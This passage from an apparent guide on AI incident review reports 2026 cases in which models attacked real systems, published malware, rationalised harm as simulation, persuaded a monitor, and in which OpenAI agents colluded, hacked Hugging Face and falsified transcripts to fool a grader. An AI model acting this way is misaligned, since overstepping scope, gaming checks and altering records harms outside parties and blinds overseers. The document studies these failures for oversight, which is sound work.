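The committee's note to draft Rule 707 lists what a judge should consider before relying on AI output, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and which it deletes, whether someone else can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system. Most of the list applies equally well to a grader that scores safety tests or a model that summarises logs, so the note is a useful starting point even if the rule never takes effect.

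The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity professionals, offers more specific advice for investigators who use AI to read evidence. It released two frameworks in 2026, one for digital forensics and one for incident response, and both were out by the start of September (Forensic Focus, *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026*, 2026). Heather Barnhart, who heads forensics teaching at SANS, developed both (SANS Institute, *Digital Forensics and Incident Response AI Frameworks*). According to Cyber Triage's *SANS vs SKL*, the forensics framework divides an investigation into six phases, from identifying evidence to reporting on it, and rates the use of AI in each as recommended, optional or never.

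SANS explained the reasoning in *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026). If an AI tool reports that a suspect visited a website and cites the browser's history database, the examiner should open that database and check, however high the tool's confidence score is. The examiner should also record the exact version of any general-purpose model used. The article's author once testified two years after collecting the evidence, and the technology had advanced considerably by then.

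The two frameworks are separate because incident responders need to know quickly what is happening and can tolerate some errors, while a forensic examiner has to validate every source file. An AI incident review usually involves both jobs. An AI summary of ten thousand log entries may be good enough for deciding which machines to disconnect that afternoon, but a person should read the entries behind any finding about what the agent did before anyone publishes it. SANS drew on practitioners' experience, so the frameworks are sensible procedure, but they don't measure how often AI tools misread logs.

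If the system under review could write to the source log, an examiner who opens that log can confirm only that the summary matches it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own logs, so an accurate summary of those parts would have been wrong about what happened.

The low threshold of Rule 901(a) is also less suited to AI oversight than to court. A court can use it because an opposing party has a reason to look for weaknesses in a record, and disclosure rules are supposed to give that party the material to find them. An overseer who accepts a developer's log on that standard may be the last person to examine it. However, an overseer does not have to either admit or exclude a record, as a judge does, and can give a doubtful log a little weight.

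Horizon's victims had lawyers and a legal right to disclosure, but courts still convicted them for years because only the Post Office and Fujitsu knew what to look for. An overseer can reduce that disadvantage by agreeing on terms of access with the developer before an incident. The agreement should require the developer to hand over its list of known faults in the logging and grading software, including those it considers irrelevant, and to name an engineer who will answer questions about them.

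## Checking an AI system's account of its own conduct

An AI system can often explain what it did. Anthropic relied on this kind of explanation when it first described its 2026 cybersecurity incidents, and withdrew its conclusion about six weeks later.

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four such incidents, including one that the company had missed in July. The same outside partner built all the exercises. Each one asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine and told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

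In the most serious case, Mythos 5 read that an employee of its fictional target would periodically install a software package whose name nobody had yet registered. It decided to publish malware under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Publishing it took more than 1,300 further actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an email account. Fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One of the computers leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database.

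Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly during the run that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's July report gave this belief as the apparent reason for the attacks and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Before anyone had tested the model's explanation, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported as fact that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

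By 31 August, Anthropic suspected "motivated reasoning" and listed what the models had known as an open question (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September it concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic said it should not have made such a strong claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It did not conclude that the model had lied, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

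### Why hundreds of statements count as one source

Anthropic counted 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment a simulation. Suppose that, when the subject comes up, a model that sincerely believes it is in a simulation says so 95% of the time, and a model that is making excuses says so 60% of the time. One such statement would then favour sincerity by about 1.6 to 1. If all 234 were independent, together they would favour it by more than 10^46 to 1.

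The model's 234 statements were not independent, because once a model has written that the internet is simulated, that sentence is part of the input for the next one. If the statements had a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the effective number of sources would make all 234 equivalent to about 1.1 independent sources.

Follow-up questions showed how much the model's answers depended on the text in front of it. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The internet was equally real at every point, but the answers changed. Soon after Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%. It dropped to nearly zero after a compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary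 so that the model can continue. It was still near zero when Mythos 5 published the malware, and rose to about 40% after a second compaction.

Instructions also had less effect as the model added more text. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

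Rerunning the model from an earlier point produces statements that depend less on one another, but they still come from the same training. In another incident, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. The replays show the mistake was typical of the model, but an overseer who counted each one as independent evidence would have become more confident in a false answer.

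### What Mythos 5 could recognise

Mythos 5 might have called the internet a simulation because it couldn't tell a real system from a simulated one. To check, Anthropic showed each tool call's output from the transcript, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly treated only about 1% that way. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

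The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even among the outputs on which the original took a position, it called fewer than 2% real. The copies' answers show that the model could read the evidence correctly, and that something in the original's longer run led it to read the same evidence differently. They don't prove that the original recognised the truth and hid it.

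Its answers also depended on who it was told would read them. The share acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described a follow-up question as a private note that the operators would not see. An honest report of a fixed belief should not change with the audience. But the promise of privacy may also have suggested that the questioner expected a confession, so the higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. Admissions were slightly rarer just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%), which Anthropic considers only weak evidence of rationalisation.

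When Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and insisted there was no risk. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although nothing had changed except that the higher figure had become inconvenient.

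### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

Questioning a model about its conduct can only produce more statements from it. Investigators can test whether a stated reason explains what the model did by resampling an edited transcript, which means changing the evidence for that reason, rerunning the model and seeing whether it acts differently. If a model attacks because it believes its target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often. Investigators have to repeat each version many times, because the same model can act differently from the same starting point. They also have to check that the edit changed what the model wrote about its situation, since an edit the model overlooked doesn't test the stated reason.

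Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript from two points. At action 58 the model was exploring the systems it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The researchers added details such as genuine security certificates to some reruns and fake ones to others. When they added signs of a real system at action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. The share of reruns in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%.

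If both figures describe the same reruns, then in at least a third of them the model both acknowledged that the target might be real and acted outside the permitted environment. It therefore did not need to be certain that it was in a simulation to continue. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation" and that it was "proceeding regardless". When asked afterwards about real-world impact, it acknowledged the possibility in 17% of reruns with realistic evidence, 10% with no change and 3% with fake evidence. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap, so that result is weaker.

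The stated belief still had some influence. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. A model that treated real and simulated targets alike would have had no reason to look for one. The July explanation was therefore partly right, but it left out that slight doubt about whether the host was real was enough for Mythos 5 to carry on.

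### The same tests on other models

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a better account of its conduct. After failing to find the hidden text on its assigned target, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company's website. It wrote openly that the site was real. When asked follow-up questions, it said the company was real in 89% of its answers and said it had permission to enter the system in 75%.

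If those answers were accurate, evidence that the model lacked permission should change its behavior, but more evidence that the company was real should not. Anthropic found this pattern. In unchanged reruns, Opus 4.7 acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old left the rate at about 67%. A banner denying permission reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

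A model's explanation can accurately describe why it acted without justifying the action. Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission probably did affect what it did, but the model had hardly examined that belief. Its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not allowed.

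The unreleased research model had appeared more careful than Mythos 5. It went looking for its target after the machine shut down, broke into a stranger's system, and stopped once it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so an overseer who read only the original transcript could wrongly conclude that the model stops when it discovers a real victim. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, so the real name had some effect, but not a reliable one. It always stopped when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real.

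If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

The research model was also biased in how it read evidence, though less so than Mythos 5. Separate copies judged 66% of its observations to be signs of a real internet, while the model had judged 31% that way in its original reasoning. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted this bias, conceding at least some in every answer, but only 28% of the answers concluded that the environment was real. In another test, the model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a target it knew was real. In 210 of those 225, it then continued with its task, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

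Its conduct changed far more when Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. It then did so every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In the incident that the July report missed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work. Those attempts are better evidence of reluctance than a later statement would be, because the model made them before anyone asked for an explanation. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident as closely.

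### What each method can miss

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity instead of its words. One of them, a natural language autoencoder, turns that activity into a short written description. Another, the template lens, measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. The limits that Anthropic gives for its methods differ enough that one can sometimes check another:

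| Method | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model may leave out considerations that affected its action |
| Asking follow-up questions | The wording affects the answer, and the answer may be biased |
| Resampling edited transcripts | The edits and simulated outputs are imperfect, and earlier bad conduct stays in the transcript |
| Interpretability tools | The autoencoder can invent things, and the template lens gives only scores for single words |

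The interpretability results hinted at doubts that Mythos 5 didn't write down. In 44 of the 234 actions in which it called its environment a simulation, the autoencoder described an internal signal as "this is real". Internal signs of uncertainty were also slightly more common when the model wrote about a simulation than in comparable text (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

In 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers, the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions of the model as rationalising. But the model was arguing in those answers that the environment was a simulation, and it would probably have continued its task afterwards, so a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" might just describe the text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. They are still some evidence because they agree with the resampling results, which don't rely on the model's description of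 itself.

### Reasoning that persuaded a monitor

Companies also use AI models to monitor other AI models, and a biased explanation can mislead these monitors too. Anthropic ran a monitor based on Opus 4.8 over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the transcript's reasoning that the environment was a simulation and the attack was therefore permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

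But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake. The same monitor caught the research model's attack, probably only because that model had noticed and written about the harm it caused, since its actions alone looked like an ordinary exercise. A separate classifier that judges each action before it runs would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

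An overseer can run a monitor twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it. If the actions look harmful only when the reasoning is hidden, the overseer should check the model's explanation against outside facts, such as whether a server address belongs to a real company. If they look harmful only when the reasoning is visible, the reasoning may reveal something that the actions don't show.

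### The UK institute's replays

AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malware into a real developer's software, was a second case for such tests. In their October 2026 study, Järviniemi and colleagues took the compaction summary made just before the model submitted its malicious code and edited it to say, in up to 16 places, that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the developer.

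Mythos 5's correct answers about harm were almost no help in predicting whether it would attack. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but after 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25.

This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one clear line was enough to stop the original upload. Part of the difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary that also contained the model's earlier plans and contradictory claims about its targets. The two tests also used different incidents, so we can't tell from them how clear a warning has to be.

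Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested in these replays, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. Opus 5.5, the only model that never attacked, may have behaved well partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

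The study also examined how well the models argued. Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

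Random mistakes should fall on both sides of a question. Errors that all favour continuing the task suggest that the task is influencing the reasoning, which is why the researchers call it motivated. However, the list may be more one-sided than the models' reasoning was, because the developer really was a person and bad arguments are easier to overlook when their conclusion is true.

### When the model is right about the simulation

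Replays are especially limited here because a model that says it is in a simulation during a replay is correct. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

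That perfect match can't show whether the belief led to the harmful action or the plan to act led to the belief, because the belief and the action would appear together either way. Only the edited transcripts can distinguish these explanations, because there the researchers changed either the belief or the action and observed the other.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested more broadly, across 100 simulated scenarios, whether models would try to deliver malware to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

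The low figures are not equally trustworthy. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The newer Claude models' reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring, but it also included suspicion of an alignment test far more often. That suspicion appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's samples. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the newer models' improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

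GPT-6 Astra's high figure is also hard to interpret, because the model wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had said it was in a simulation while attacking a real person.

### How faithfully a chain of thought reports reasons

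Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it states the considerations that determined what the model did. A simple test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the answer changes. Suppose the hint changes a model's answer in 40 of 100 cases, but the reasoning mentions the hint in only 10 of them. In the other 30, the reasoning gives reasons for the answer but omits the hint that changed it. Those reasons may sound as good as any others, so an overseer who read only the text could not identify the 30.

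Tests like this are possible because the experimenter knows what caused the change, which an overseer reviewing an incident usually doesn't. Anthropic bases its warning about unstated reasons on its own evaluations of Mythos 5 and on work by Betley and colleagues published in 2026. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the UK replay runs in which models attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered the harm, or it may have considered it without writing that down, and the overseer can't tell which by rereading the text.

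An explanation can also be unfaithful without being deliberately so. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by saying the setting was fake, and it was right about the setting. Anthropic looked for a single cause of the bias and did not find one, but it thinks that leaving certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably contributed.

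Training can also teach a model to write for whoever judges it. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after it began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Caveats normally make an explanation more believable, but they add little credibility when the model was rewarded for including them.

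Training that scores the reasoning text itself is the greatest danger to the chain of thought as evidence. METR had asked about this kind of training pressure in its 2025 review. Anthropic tries to avoid it, but found that a fraction of its training runs had scored the reasoning by accident. It traced this to several configuration errors, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software. An overseer who plans to rely on a model's reasoning should ask whether any part of the model's training scored that text, and how the developer checked.

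## Reviewing an incident when the AI system altered the record

An overseer who doubts an AI system's explanation can usually check it against the record of what the system did. But reviewers of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that some of OpenAI's agents had altered that record.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. METR published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR's report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

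### Why the agents altered their transcripts

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

METR cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target program can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. That share should be at least 30% if the estimate is right, so either the estimate is too high or some models reached the answer in a way the test did not allow.

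Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to see how they got the string. So they looked for ways to make a transcript show a legitimate solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include a transcript check, so the altered transcripts were left for the people who later investigated the attack to read.

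### How much of the record was false

The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts. In at least 96 (about 7%), some recorded action or result differed from what had happened. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot.

Far fewer than 7% of entries were false, because most transcripts were extremely long and each altered one contained only a few false entries. An entry picked at random is therefore almost certain to be accurate. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent with something to hide would not falsify entries at random.

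METR thinks 96 is an undercount, because it came across several altered transcripts that its search had missed. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates put the figure at around half, but they used looser criteria and included other kinds of tampering with the scorer. The reviewers' first search for deception missed the altered actions. The reviewers learned of the alterations only on their third visit, so if they had stopped after the second, they would have had little reason to doubt the actions in the transcripts.

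METR looked for subtler or more extensive alterations and found none. It accepts that a sufficiently good alteration might be impossible to detect from the transcript. But it sees a wide gap between the crude tests it found and an undetectable alteration, and would expect to have seen some cases in between.

That argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether the search's misses are independent. Suppose there were ten in-between cases and the search had an even chance of catching each one. If its misses were independent, it would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. However, METR attributes most of the known misses to its AI classifiers having trouble following complicated alterations. A more skilful alteration would probably be even harder to follow, so the search could have missed all ten for the same reason.

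### What the reviewers could still use

The agents seemed uninterested in changing their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Agents wrote openly about cheating, faking evidence and the attack being outside their task, and these admissions are more believable than excuses would be.

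METR also searched for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning and found none. This is weaker evidence than the admissions, because METR could only look for such plans in the reasoning itself, and an agent that had learned to keep things out of its reasoning would probably have kept the plan out too.

The altered transcripts could still show what an agent had known when it acted. The alterations could hide what an agent did, but they didn't let it see anything the transcript left out. The agents also had to prepare each alteration, and the transcripts recorded those preparations.

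The archive of messages, a second large source, held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never saw one succeed. It considers material changes unlikely but can't exclude them, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the archive by 19 July, before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and METR had no transcripts from that period.

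An unaltered message could still appear under the wrong name, since any agent could post under any name. One agent accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published signing keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent then seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Because the agents had signed fewer than 1% of the messages, the reviewers identified authors by finding where in the transcripts an agent had written each message, rather than relying on signatures.

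Hugging Face's records came from outside OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to a break-in it had announced four days earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

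Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, as well as credentials and an outside storage account that matched those used by OpenAI's agents. The credentials alone could have matched by coincidence, because the agents had found some of theirs on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But all three matches together are hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were involved.

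An AI system can sometimes reach records held by another organisation. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they might have been able to change some records there. To fake the match between the two companies' records, though, they would have had to plant the same false details in both, and those details incriminated them.

The outside records also helped confirm the transcripts. Hugging Face reported that it had locked the agents out on 13 July, and in transcripts from that day agents wrote that their credentials had stopped working. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July. OpenAI contributed to that account, so the records Hugging Face collected before the two companies exchanged findings are better evidence than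 the account itself.

### Whether the agents meant to mislead people

METR found that whenever agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, the reason was to fool the automated scorer. METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

The agents' behavior supports this finding, as do their words. They left their reasoning full of admissions and concentrated on the actions they thought the scorer would check. An agent trying to deceive a human investigator would have had good reason to clean up its reasoning, because the investigator would read it.

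But the agents did mislead people outside OpenAI. One used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled the change routine diagnostics. METR's search also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, but none did.

METR says it cannot rule out that its scans missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. OpenAI's similar conclusion adds limited support because the two investigations used overlapping records and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. There is good evidence that agents usually aimed to fool the scorer, but much weaker evidence that none ever tried to fool an investigator.

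When AI agents alter a record to influence a scorer, the change can mislead a person just as badly. For an overseer trying to establish what happened, the agents' motive matters mainly because it suggests which parts of the record they would have changed.

### Measuring what was missing

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, so the reviewers didn't know how much they were missing. To find out, they sampled 100 messages from the message archive. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the reviewers found only three of the agents that had written them in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

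OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. When the reviewers sampled another 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more, leaving one untraced. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this, because if the true figure were only 95%, a sample of 100 would contain at most one miss only about 4% of the time. The sample doesn't establish the exact figure, since a true figure of 97% would give a result this good about one time in five.

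An overseer who receives a selection of records can estimate how much is missing by using a second record of events that the first should also contain. The overseer takes a random sample of events from the second record and checks how many appear in the first. This works only if whoever chose the first record did not also trim the second to match.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 test cases, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The test cases came disproportionately from stretches with many clock readings, and the worst error was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the reviewers' estimates were within minutes of them.

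One altered action seemed to predate the message board. METR thinks this was probably an error in the timing, the transcript order or the classification. That may well be right, but an investigator should keep a list of such exceptions, because they would also be the first sign that the accepted timeline was wrong.

The reviewers also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5's explanations by changing the evidence and rerunning the model. The reviewers at OpenAI could not do this, so they could describe what the agents wrote about their reasons but not test whether those reasons had affected what the agents did.

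Readers of the published report see less of the evidence than the reviewers did. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others and marked the parts whose meaning it was unsure of.

### When AI agents do the investigating

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300. The reviewers therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

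These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR calls them "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The most revealing error was in an AI analyst's summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The summary did not make clear that the agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive, which METR says made it substantially misleading. When the reviewers asked another AI analyst to look again, it suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too concerning. Its reasons were that other agents on the message board had approved the change, and that the agent might have believed the code's owner had approved it too.

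METR found no sign that either analyst was lying. It had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. That is a serious weakness in a search for deception, because the analyst has to recognise deception even when the deceiver describes it as something else. The second analyst's opinion also added little, since AI judges from the same company tend to make the same mistakes.

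GPT-5.6 Sol was also an interested party, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately given a misleading account, and worried that reading about agents helping one another might make the model more inclined to protect them.

AI analysts were still worth using, because most of the transcripts would otherwise have gone unread. They were most trustworthy when they pointed to a passage that a person could check, and least trustworthy when they reported finding nothing. An overseer can measure this weakness by adding transcripts that contain known deceptive acts and counting how many of those acts the analyst describes plainly. Using a model from another developer would also help, although the two models might still make some of the same errors.

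### Comparing OpenAI's report

The two reports conflict on the altered records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log from the one METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and could not address the point. If an unaffected log exists, comparing it with the 96 altered transcripts would show what the agents actually did, and comparing it with the other 1,200 would show how many alterations METR missed.

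The reports also differ on motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR had an AI analyst classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Roughly 60% seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, and about 30% in solutions or other agents' runs. The reviewers didn't have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The difference matters because an agent studying the scorer is looking for a way to make false evidence pass.

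The accounts are close on timing. METR says agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI says 16:07. But METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details, so the two sources are not independent. They disagree on a smaller detail, the number of working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. METR says two, and OpenAI says 14.

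OpenAI's report covers a longer period. It says that agents were already leaving messages for one another in May, and that when a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about these missed warnings. Admissions like these are among the more credible parts of OpenAI's report.

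### How independent the review was

Critics of the review objected that OpenAI chose the dates and could remove information before publication. They also complained that OpenAI limited the reviewers to seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Some critics refused to call the review independent because METR would need OpenAI's goodwill to take part in another investigation.

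METR concedes part of this. It says it knew a harsh review might discourage developers from inviting outside reviewers, and that this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment apart from the computing credit, and OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back and gave them more data after they described gaps in what they had.

Readers should count the work as one source, although it carries the names of two organisations. The PDF version of METR's report describes the Redwood Research member as a contractor for METR, and the three reviewers shared the same data and analysts.

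If METR's dependence on OpenAI biased the report, the bias probably favored OpenAI. Findings that embarrass the company, such as the altered transcripts, therefore warrant less skepticism than reassuring ones, such as the agents' apparent lack of interest in deceiving people. The bias could also have affected what METR left out, which readers can't judge from the published text.

### The 44 incidents in the Frontier Risk Report

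Other AI agents had falsified evidence before the Hugging Face agents did. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and collected incidents in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intentions. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR explains that it scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence).

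METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. One agent made a mock web application and offered a screenshot of it as proof of its work. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* also cites this example. As with Craig Wright's screenshots of bank records, it would have been better to check the original, here by opening the application and trying to use it.

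The share of cases that involved both, 25 of 44 (57%), does not measure how often agents deceive people. METR chose the 18 cases it found most interesting from its own tests, took 24 from public documents, and received two anonymously from companies. Anthropic's publications supplied 21 of the cases, perhaps only because Anthropic published more detail than other developers. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the cases within each level of severity, and seven of the cases involved that model.

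No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That follows for these 44, but we can infer little from them about how often agents successfully erase evidence, because an incident with no remaining evidence would be unlikely to reach the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases.

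The terms of the assessment could also keep information from readers. METR let companies withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. A reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

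### Ranking records by who could write to them

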